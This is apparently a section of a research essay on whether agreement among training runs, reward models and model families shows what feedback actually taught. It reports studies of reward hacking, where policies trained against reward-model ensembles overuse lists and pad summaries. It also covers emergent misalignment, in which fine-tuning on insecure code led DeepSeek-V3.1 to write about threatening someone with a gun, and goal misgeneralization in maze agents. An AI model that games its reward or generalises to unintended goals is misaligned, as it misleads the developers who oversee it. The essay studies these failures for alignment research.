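Architecture can also affect whether seeds agree. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a classification task in which a counting rule and a hierarchical rule both fit the training labels. LSTMs consistently learned the hierarchical rule, whereas transformers learned different rules depending on their seeds and training settings. The transformers' disagreement shows that the labels did not require the hierarchical rule, though the LSTMs alone might have suggested that they did. The LSTMs' agreement must therefore have come from their own bias.

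### Two multiplication tables that partly agree

The same type of ambiguity can lead seeds to split evenly, split unevenly or all agree. An experiment on abstract algebra shows this with competing rules that are exactly defined. A group is a set of elements with an operation that combines any two of them into a third, subject to a few laws. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, because one rearrangement followed by another amounts to a third. A multiplication table lists the result of the operation for every pair of elements. The experimenters chose pairs of groups of equal size and trained small networks only on the cells where the two tables agree. They used the remaining cells to test which table each network followed.

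In one pair of groups, each element is a number from 0 to 47 and a switch that is on or off. Both groups add the numbers as on a clock with 48 hours, and both combine the switches in the same way. In the second group, however, if the first element's switch is on, the second number is multiplied by 25 before the addition. On this clock, multiplying by 25 changes odd numbers but not even ones. For example, combining 5, with its switch on, and 3 gives 5 + 3 = 8 in the first group. In the second group, 3 becomes 75 − 48 = 27, so the result is 32. The tables therefore differ only in the quarter of cells where the first switch is on and the second number is odd.

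Networks trained on the other three quarters learned only the first group. It is commutative, so the order of the two elements does not matter, and the experimenters suspected that this made it simpler for the networks. But they could not find a measure of a group's complexity that predicted in general which group the networks would learn.

Another pair consisted of the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects and a different group with 120 elements. Their tables agree in 55 per cent of cells. Of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, about 4 learned the group of rearrangements and 6 learned the other group. The remaining 90 or so fitted the training cells but completed neither table. The ten or so networks that learned a group are too few to establish which group is the more likely outcome, but they prove that the training cells allowed both.

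For a third pair of groups, with 24 elements each, the experimenters trained 10,000 networks. Of these, 6.5 per cent learned the group of rearrangements of four objects, 0.5 per cent learned its rival, and 93 per cent learned neither. At these rates, a study of 100 networks would have a 61 per cent chance of containing none that learned the rival (0.995¹⁰⁰). Even among networks that learned one of the two groups, ten chosen at random would all have learned the more common one about 48 per cent of the time.

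In all three pairs, two complete tables fitted every training cell. A researcher who had tried only the 48-number pair would have seen the trained models agree, and could not have learned from that agreement that the training cells left a quarter of the table undetermined. The experimenters knew this only because they had built the second table themselves.

### Path dependence

Models trained with different seeds can agree because training leads to the same behaviour whichever path it takes. Hebbar and Hubinger's essay *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes affect what the model learns early, which affects how the finished model handles new situations. For example, an assistant that happens to learn about length first may never learn about correctness.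 When it is low, the order of learning makes little difference, so runs with different seeds or slightly different settings end up behaving alike.

The essay distinguishes consistency between runs from consistency over time. Ten runs might all learn "be correct" early and then replace it with "be brief" towards the end. Their finished models would agree, but a test halfway through training would have misled the developer. The essay leaves open how closely the two kinds of consistency are related, and takes no firm position on whether path dependence is generally high or low. It probably varies between training processes.

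Yang and Park found high path dependence in their networks trained on the geography of cities. They took ten seeds and combined the starting weights from each with the data order from every other, which gave ninety new pretraining runs. How well a network generalised after fine-tuning depended on the combination of starting weights and data order. A seed's original result did not predict the results of new runs that reused only its starting weights or only its data order.

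The multiplication experiment adds evidence that a network can lose a rule while still fitting the feedback. The experimenters first taught networks the complete multiplication table for rearrangements of five objects, using cells sampled from all parts of it. They then trained the networks further on only the cells shared with the rival group's table. About 7 per cent of the networks partly lost the original table while still answering every shared cell correctly, and a few of these later recovered it.

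Other results suggest that large models become more alike as training continues. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how differently models from separate seeds distribute probability over the next token. The models became more similar early in training, then diverged sharply and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. Convergence was less reliable for rare tokens and words that carry content than for common tokens and grammatical words such as "the". The measure averages over text and does not test particular rules compatible with the training data, so models could score as very similar and still give different answers when tested on one of those rules.

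Low path dependence would explain why ten seeds agree, but not which rule they agree on. A learner has low path dependence whether it always learns "be brief" or always learns "be correct". Hebbar and Hubinger point out that low path dependence gives less reason to worry about differences in alignment between laboratories, because small changes in procedure would not matter much. But if the common outcome is an unintended rule, laboratories with similar methods would all produce models that follow it, and none would see a disagreeing run that could alert them to the problem.

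## How independent are two runs, two model families or two laboratories?

A developer who cannot afford hundreds of runs might hope to learn more from a few runs that have less in common. The runs could start from different pretrained models, belong to different model families, or come from different laboratories. Each of these changes removes a possible cause of agreement, but even the largest leaves many others.

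### Ten runs can count as fewer than two

Survey statisticians discount answers that are alike for a common reason, such as those from members of one household. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply the same correction to panels of AI models that score answers. If n results have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

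independent results. The average of the n results is then as uncertain as the average of n_eff independent ones. Ten runs count as ten if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.8, and however many runs the developer adds, the number never exceeds 2.

Fine-tuning runs that start from one pretrained model can be even more alike than that. Yang and Park's 278 networks had pretraining losses within 5 per cent of one another, yet scored from 7 to 50 per cent on questions that mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Always answering with the most common angle would score 10 per cent. Networks whose pretraining had never related the two regions reached at most 20 per cent, so Yang and Park counted any score up to 20.5 per cent as a failure to generalise. By this standard, 216 networks failed, and only 15 scored 30 per cent or more.

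The next table gives the results for the seven networks that Yang and Park fine-tuned with fourteen seeds each.

| Group, by first result | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 33.6% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Good | 31.5% | 34.2% | 35.5% |
| Boundary | 16.9% | 22.8% | 34.7% |
| Boundary | 13.9% | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Boundary | 9.3% | 12.9% | 30.8% |
| Failed | 4.9% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
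| Failed | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

A team with one of the last two networks would see fourteen failures in fourteen runs and could easily conclude that the fine-tuning examples cannot teach a network to relate the two regions. A team with the first network would see fourteen successes and might conclude that the same examples do teach this. Both outcomes were compatible with the examples, and the pretrained network largely determined which one occurred. Since most of the 278 networks failed, wrongly concluding that the examples cannot teach the relation would be the more common mistake.

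Yang and Park chose these seven networks to cover the whole range, which exaggerates the influence of pretraining. They also picked 43 networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. Among these, the pretraining seed accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy, compared with 90 per cent among the chosen seven. The 74 per cent share is also the correlation between two fine-tuning runs from the same network, so it can serve as ρ in the formula. Ten fine-tuning runs from one network then count as about 1.3 independent runs. Two runs from different pretraining seeds count as 2, more than any number of fine-tuning runs from a single network.

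Choosing a network with a low pretraining loss would not have avoided the problem. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalised best, about as many as chance would produce. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 networks from the point where each had reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent.

Changing more than the seed during fine-tuning may not make runs much more independent either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, which also made its answers to unrelated questions more harmful. They varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell, looking for a run that fitted the advice equally well but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. They found no clear case, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they added test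 questions. The model's internal activity on a question before this fine-tuning also partly predicted how harmful its answer would be afterwards (R² between 0.2 and 0.5). The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different solutions with the same fault.

### What fine-tuning runs inherit

Yang and Park traced the inherited difference to the networks' representations, the patterns of numbers that a network computes internally for each city. In one experiment, they supplied every city's true coordinates to the network's inner layers throughout training, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17 to 90 per cent. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17 per cent, so the improvement depended on the coordinates being correct.

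They then took two networks that had failed and trained them to reproduce the internal representation of a network that had generalised well. This training continued during fine-tuning, after which the two networks scored 28 and 27 per cent on the mixed questions, up from less than 10. They also trained the same two networks to reproduce the good network's outputs instead. The networks' next-token predictions matched the good network's more often, but their accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 7 per cent. Two models can therefore become more similar on familiar text without becoming more similar in how they generalise.

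The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a set of small language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. They then asked which country the person lives in, although the training text had never put the two facts together. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent across ten pretraining seeds of the 160-million-weight model, and from 30 to 54 per cent for the 410-million-weight model. Copying the representation of a good network into the worst 160-million-weight model raised its accuracy from 22 to 40 per cent. These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown how large the effect is in a pretraining run that costs millions of dollars. Yang and Park also did not find a measurement of the pretrained network that reliably predicts which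 runs will generalise.

### Reward models from five pretrainings

*Helping or Herding?* compared pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds in reward models. Its researchers pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes. Each pretraining seed determined the model's starting weights and which part of a large web-text collection it saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same human judgements, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 did almost equally well on data similar to their training data. At the largest size, with 3 billion weights, they agreed with human judgements of summaries 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

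The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 newly generated outputs. The table shows how often two reward models made the same choice. Two models choosing at random would agree 6 per cent of the time.

| Task and model size | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million weights | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 3 billion weights | 57% | 40% |
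| Assistant's answers, 220 million weights | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant's answers, 3 billion weights | 55% | 44% |

Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often than those with different seeds, on both tasks and at both sizes. The difference was smaller for the larger models, mainly because larger models with the same seed agreed less often than smaller models with the same seed.

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model shared some of their overestimates. When a 3-billion-weight reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. The difference was 1.96 points when scored by other reward models from the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by those from other pretrainings. A developer who checks a reward model against another fine-tuning of the same pretrained model will therefore tend to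 get too favourable a result.

Reward models can still disagree when they share a pretrained model. Even the reward models that shared a pretraining run chose different outputs between 30 and 45 per cent of the time. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a more restricted experiment, in which ten reward models shared one frozen Gemma model and only the final part, which turns the model's internal activity into a score, was trained separately. The ten still gave the same answers substantially different scores, with an average variance above 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this variance may be harmless, because a reward model can add a constant to all its scores for a prompt and still fit the preference labels equally well. But the result is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning runs from one base model will always look consistent.

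### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Combining several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores, can correct mistakes that the models don't share. *Helping or Herding?* used 3-billion-weight reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared each choice with a summary from the original system. The chosen summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble of five fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 90 per cent with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately.

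The improvement stops at mistakes that the members have in common. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models for high scores from the reward models, five faults appeared that even an ensemble of five pretrainings did not prevent:

- The assistant overused lists. They made up about 8 per cent of the answers that people had judged, but about half of the assistant's answers after training with the ensemble. The same happened with three of its five members.
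- Summaries of online posts became about twice as long.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- The summaries trained for accuracy also left out numbers and other specific details.

The human judgements may have contributed to some of these faults. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more, but training pushed length and copying far beyond anything the raters had seen. Lists, however, were equally common among the answers that raters preferred and those they rejected. The reward models' preference for lists therefore more likely came from something else they shared, although raters may have favoured lists for certain kinds of question.

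The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning generally leads a language model to produce outputs unlike any in the preference data, and that the reward models all extrapolate to these outputs in the same mistaken way. Disagreement within an ensemble is supposed to warn the developer about unfamiliar outputs, but the reward models disagree little about these.

Afrin and Shihab show why the scores alone cannot reveal such a mistake. Suppose that each judge's error on an answer is c + u, where c is common to all the judges and u is the judge's own, independent of the rest. For n judges, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

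Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

Expected disagreement = ((n − 1)/n) Var(u).

Adding judges shrinks the second term of the first formula but does not change Var(c). The second formula does not contain c, so disagreement can be close to zero even when the common error is large.

They also prove, more generally, that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from the panel's scores alone. If five reward models all score lists two points higher than the same content in prose, lists may really be two points better, or all five models may overrate them by two points. The scores would be identical in both cases. Detecting such an error takes evidence from outside the panel or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

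Outside evidence may not be independent either. The larger reward model that compared the summaries in *Helping or Herding?* was trained on the same human judgements as the models it was checking. When the researchers instead used a language model not trained on those judgements, they found more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

Afrin and Shihab tried to measure how independent real reward models are, using five from three families. A panel of four counted as about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. But they measured those errors against another AI model's scores, and their theory implies that random mistakes by that model look exactly like an error shared by the whole panel. The true number of independent judges could therefore be higher. Two candidates for the scoring model agreed moderately on school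 mathematics (rank correlation 0.42) but tended to disagree on open-ended questions (−0.21), so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended questions.

### Reward models built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Changing the pretraining seed keeps the same model design and source of text, but switching to another company's pretrained model changes those too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

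Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. A developer who compared only Llama-based reward models could have mistaken their shared emphasis on achievement for a value that the human raters held.

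Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two families narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

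These results suggest that enough preferences can replace part of an inherited bias with something closer to what the raters chose. They do not establish how many preferences are enough, because the experiment followed only two dimensions of value and others may take longer to settle. Gaps also remained between reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, although that team's method deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities and may also have preserved its biases.

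### Insecure code in twelve open models

Model families can also differ in whether a behaviour appears. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first noticed it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after training the model on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in twelve open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS), ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion weights.

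The researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also fine-tuned them on secure code as a control, because any further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another AI model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Given the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

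The researchers counted a model as misaligned on a seed if its average score was significantly lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Only two of the twelve models met this standard on both seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than its controls, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three models met it on one seed, six met it on neither, and one had results for only one seed.

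The training produced a large effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 on both seeds, but did not produce it consistently in most of the other models. Someone who had repeated the experiment only on DeepSeek-V3.1 could reasonably have expected the effect in the others too. Agreement among DeepSeek runs is therefore a weak guide for a developer who releases a Llama model.

The figure of two in twelve makes the models look more different than they may be. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower than its control on its first seed, almost the same as Qwen3-235B's 1.02. But Llama's result was less precise and narrowly missed the threshold for significance (p = 0.051), so the researchers classed the model as inconsistent. With only two seeds, the result of a third is also very uncertain.

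The study also cannot separate the effect of a model's family from that of its size. Both consistent cases were models with more than 200 billion weights, and a Qwen model with 4 billion weights showed no effect. The effect tended to grow with size (r = 0.67), but this correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, with the same 671 billion weights, met the standard on only one seed.

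The amount of training mattered as well. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. Someone comparing the same models after fewer training steps could have found them all still aligned and mistaken this agreement for a lasting property.

The twelve models did agree after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, when all of them became significantly misaligned on the same sentences. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this advice is much closer than insecure code to the subjects of the test, which include harm and human safety. The examples may therefore have taught the tested behaviour almost directly, so that each model's own bias had less effect on the result. Agreement across four families and a range of sizes is better evidence that the examples had an effect than agreement across seeds of one model would be, although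 all four families use the transformer design.

### What laboratories share

Two laboratories that train their models separately seem more independent than two seeds or two sizes of one model, but they may still have several things in common.

Models from two developers get much of their pretraining text from the same public web, so both can learn a mistaken belief or an association that is common there. Both are probably transformers, whose strong bias toward simple functions can lead them to the same shortcut. Some developers start from an open model instead of pretraining their own, so models from different developers can share a base. All ten of the public reward models that Christian and colleagues compared came from two base families.

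Laboratories can also collect similar feedback. They often write principles for their models, such as being helpful and assuming good intentions, and base their annotators' guidelines on them. If annotators at two laboratories are short of time and reward answers that sound confident, both models can learn the same error.

Training on text that other models wrote is another link between models, and Anthropic includes such text in its description of Claude's pretraining. A model can pick up a visible habit, such as using many lists, by imitating this text. Hidden influence appears to be more limited. Yang and Park cite research in which training on a model's outputs passed on its traits through apparently unrelated text, but only when both models had the same base. In their own work with Pythia, training on another model's outputs raised agreement about the next token to between 92 and 96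 per cent, but accuracy on the new two-step questions hardly changed. Two laboratories' models could therefore sound very similar without following the same rule on a probe.

Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these links contributes, because most of the relevant training data are private. Afrin and Shihab cite two studies from 2025 that found correlated failures across large model families. These correlations are a good reason to count two laboratories as fewer than two independent sources, but they do not show what causes the failures to correlate.

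### Agreement and divergence between four developers

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. One was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4's response favoured the lower price, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability. The researchers scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured or opposed the values at stake.

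At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Priorities also varied by developer. For instance, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, and OpenAI's models put more on efficiency. Because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, these figures do not measure how often the models would differ in ordinary use. They mainly used Claude models for the scoring, which could also have affected the results.

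This divergence is good evidence that web text, transformers and whatever else the four developers share did not determine how a model resolves these conflicts. It does not prove that any one developer's feedback left the choice undetermined. Disagreement between runs with different seeds can prove this because those runs receive the same feedback, whereas each developer has its own principles and labels. The researchers caution that pretraining data and other parts of training could explain some of the differences.

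All twelve models, however, refused requests that involved a risk of child grooming more often than they refused requests in general. The four companies presumably want this behaviour, and it is encouraging that every model showed it despite their different overall refusal rates. But the result does not show whether each company's feedback was necessary to produce it. Companies that all regard child safety as a priority may have given similar feedback, and the web text they share also condemns such abuse. To find out which mattered, someone would have to change either the feedback or the web text and retrain.

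The study also found a kind of agreement among models whose answers differed. Five OpenAI models gave varied responses to the most divisive requests, but it was 5 to 13 times as common for all five to break at least one of the company's published principles on these requests as on others. Often the principles conflicted. If a request might serve either harmless research or an attack, a model that helps may break a safety rule, and one that refuses may fail to assume good intentions. Another OpenAI model trained on the same principles would face the same conflict, whatever its seed.

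## What happens when the feedback is changed and the learner is kept?

A developer who retrains the same learner on different feedback can attribute any consistent change in behaviour to the feedback, which a comparison between companies' models does not allow. If the reward led ten assistants to choose "28" for February, ten new assistants trained with a reward that favours the longer answer should choose the longer answer.

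### The opposite-intention test

Before retraining, the developer can ask whether someone with the opposite intention could have given the same feedback. A second developer, who wants brief answers whether or not they are right, would also have rewarded "30" for April and "Canberra" for Australia. If both developers used the same learner and the same seed, they would get the same model, and its answer about February would go against what at least one of them intended. The rewards therefore cannot have favoured either correctness or brevity over the other, however many runs agree.

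The same question applies to the experiments with agents and language models. A designer who wanted Langosco and colleagues' agent to run to the end of the level could have used the coin to mark the finish, and would have given the same reward in every training level. A designer who wanted a language model that always picks option A would have rewarded the same answers as Mishra and colleagues did.

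In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a related condition for a single training level. Let R be the intended goal, R̃ a rival goal, and V^R(π; θ) the reward that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in level θ under goal R. The level provides no evidence against the rival if

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

which means that every best way of pursuing the rival goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. This can be true even of a level that seems to separate the two goals. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the rival goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere but walls cut it off, every route earns nothing, so heading for the corner costs nothing. About 7 per cent of the mazes in which the researchers placed the cheese at random were unsolvable in this way.

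The opposite-intention test covers only the rivals that someone thinks of. Few people would have imagined a designer who wanted a maze agent to follow the green channel of an image. The test also does not measure how strong the evidence is when the two designers' feedback would have differed. For example, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences, and in some pairs the second sentence reused the words of the first. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) reports that 90 per cent of these pairs had the label "implies" and 10 per cent did not. Someone who wanted a model to rely on shared words would have labelled that 10 per cent differently, so the labels contained evidence against the shortcut that many copies of BERT followed.

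### Dose-response curves

When the feedback contains little or no evidence against a rival rule, the developer can add disambiguating examples and retrain. Trying several amounts is more informative than trying one. The developer can plot a dose-response curve by preparing training sets that differ only in their share of disambiguating examples, training several runs of the same learner on each, and measuring how often the models follow the intended rule on probes. With none of these examples, the learner's bias determines which rule the models follow. The share at which the behaviour changes indicates how much evidence it takes to overcome that bias.

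Langosco and colleagues changed their agents' behaviour by moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels, but they tried no smaller share above zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares in three maze games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in another, it is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and only chests earn a reward. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, while the test mazes have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that values keys in themselves wastes time gathering them. The researchers tried shares from 0.001 to 10 per cent for the training mazes that separate the intended goal from its rival, plus 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

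Ordinary training draws mazes at random from this mixture. In the corner and key games, agents trained this way learned the unintended goal until about 10 per cent of the mazes were separating mazes. In the dish game, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. Agents trained with smaller shares still did well in familiar mazes, but in the test mazes they competently pursued the unintended goal.

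Rare evidence may have no effect because failing on it barely lowers the average reward. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of separating mazes. An agent that fails in all of these but is perfect elsewhere loses at most α on average. If α is 0.001, its average reward is within 0.001 of the best possible, and training that gets only that close to the optimum may never correct it. Longer training can get closer. When 0.1 per cent of mazes in the dish game were separating, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the unintended goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the methods described next achieved in 200 million.

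### Training on the mazes where the agent does worst

These methods are based on regret, the reward that a policy loses in a level by not acting in the best possible way:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Minimax-regret training searches for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over mixtures of levels. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in the separating mazes, however rare they are. A program that searches for high-regret mazes therefore tends to find them and train the mouse on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum earns within ε of the maximum on any mixture of levels. Maximising average reward offers no such guarantee when α is no larger than ε.

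Practical algorithms only approximate this ideal. One of the algorithms tested stores randomly generated mazes and replays those with the highest estimated regret. Another also edits the stored mazes to make similar ones. In the corner game, every version of these methods learned to seek the cheese when 1 per cent of the mazes separated the goals, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The most successful version edited mazes and calculated the exact best possible reward in each one. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of such mazes tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

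Few real tasks allow that exact calculation. When the editing method instead estimated the best possible reward from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated how much reward they were missing there. The edits in the main experiments also could not turn an ordinary maze into a separating one, so the method had no separating mazes to amplify when their share was zero. With edits that could make this change, the method succeeded even when the share was zero.

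The share of separating mazes needed depends on the learner as well as on the game. The researchers had deliberately made the dish prominent by showing its position in six channels of the agent's input, while the cheese had one. When the dish also had only one, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly reliable even with small shares of separating mazes. The figure of 1 per cent for the dish game therefore applies to the six-channel encoding.

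### Ease of extraction against weight of evidence

Lovering and colleagues tested whether they could predict the necessary dose from how easily a network can detect each of two competing features. They measured this with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a feature when the recipient already has the inputs. The sender trains a classifier on the first block of labels, uses its predictions to shorten the next block, and continues with larger and larger blocks. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits. If s is the shortcut and t is the intended feature, the relative extractability of t is

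MDL(s) / MDL(t),

so a low value means that the intended feature is much harder to detect than the shortcut.

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to describe. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contained the shortcut without the intended feature. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took about 398,000 bits, the network failed to learn that this feature alone determined the label, even when a large part of the training set contradicted the shortcut.

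In the second experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the shortcut was a singular noun before the verb. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model scored almost perfectly. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, T5 learned it without any counterexamples. The labels fitted both rules in those cases, so agreement on the intended rule would have been bias-driven. The researchers caution that they have not shown that extractability causes these differences.

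Pretraining can make the intended feature easier to use. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning runs based on 13 RoBERTa models, most of which differed in their starting weights or amount of pretraining text. Models with more pretraining needed fewer examples that distinguished a grammatical rule from a superficial one before they followed the grammatical rule. Those pretrained on 100 million or a billion words followed it reliably only when such examples made up 1 per cent of the training data.

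The same trade-off appears when the feedback is a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. A second model rewarded positive text when the prompt had an intended feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and negative text when it did not. At first, a shortcut, such as the word "review" before the rating, always accompanied the intended feature. The share of counterexamples needed to stop the shortcut from misleading GPT-2 was 1, 5 and 50 per cent in three tasks of increasing difficulty. These figures exclude runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so they describe only runs in which training had worked.

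### A preference that follows the training text

In a study of English verbs, models agreed, and their agreement depended on the data. English speakers say "She donated the books to the library" but avoid "She donated the library the books", although "She gave the library the books" is normal. The theory of statistical preemption holds that people learn to avoid the odd form because they keep encountering another form with the same meaning in its place.

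Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, measured the surprisal of each form in language models. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it after the preceding words. They subtracted the average surprisal per word of the usual form from that of the unusual form, so a positive difference shows a preference for the usual one. In all fourteen models, which came from four families, this preference was largest with verbs that occur mostly in one form. This pattern might reflect the English text the models were trained on, or a bias that all fourteen shared.

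To separate these explanations, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on different sets of 5,000 sentences. Three of the sets varied how often ten verbs appeared in each form. The control set had balanced data for ten other verbs. They used five seeds for each set.

| Fine-tuning text | Preference before (bits per word) | Average change | Range over five seeds |
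|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified: usual form three times as frequent | 0.94 | +0.73 | +0.66 to +0.84 |
| Attenuated: both forms equally frequent | 0.91 | −0.43 | −0.49 to −0.38 |
| Reversed: unusual form three times as frequent | 0.93 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.24 |
| Control verbs: balanced data | 0.96 | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.06 |

All five seeds moved in the predicted direction on each of the first three sets. A rise of 0.73 bits means the probability of a word in the unusual form, relative to the usual one, fell on average to about 0.6 of its previous value. Results for verbs the researchers had not targeted barely changed. The runs on the amplified and attenuated sets used the same learner, so the learner's bias alone cannot explain why their preferences moved in opposite directions.

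The size of the changes is harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues expected amplification to have a larger effect than reversal because, in their theory, an established form suppresses its competitor. They acknowledge that GPT-2's pretraining text already favoured the usual form, so the reversed set may have had more to overcome. Neither explanation clearly explains why the reversed set, which favoured the unusual form, moved the preference less than the balanced set did. After training on the reversed set, the average preference for the usual form was still about 0.64 bits, so the new sentences had weakened the preference learned in pretraining without reversing it.

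All of these runs started from one small pretrained model, and the seeds changed only the fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that this model's preference responds to its training text, but not how much the same sentences would change a different model's preference.

### Learning an exception instead of the rule

A model can answer a new kind of training example correctly without adopting the intended rule. If the developer adds many questions about February, the assistant might learn to be brief except when a question mentions February. Its answers to those questions would improve, and models trained from ten different seeds might all improve in the same way but still give the shorter, less accurate answer when asked how many days are in a year.

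Cruz and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Their counterexamples contained the shortcut without the intended feature, and adding more of them generally improved results on new prompts of that kind. They also tested prompts that contained the intended feature without the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. More counterexamples clearly improved results on these prompts only in the task based on ratings. In the other tasks, the model may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt, or come to rely on another wrong feature.

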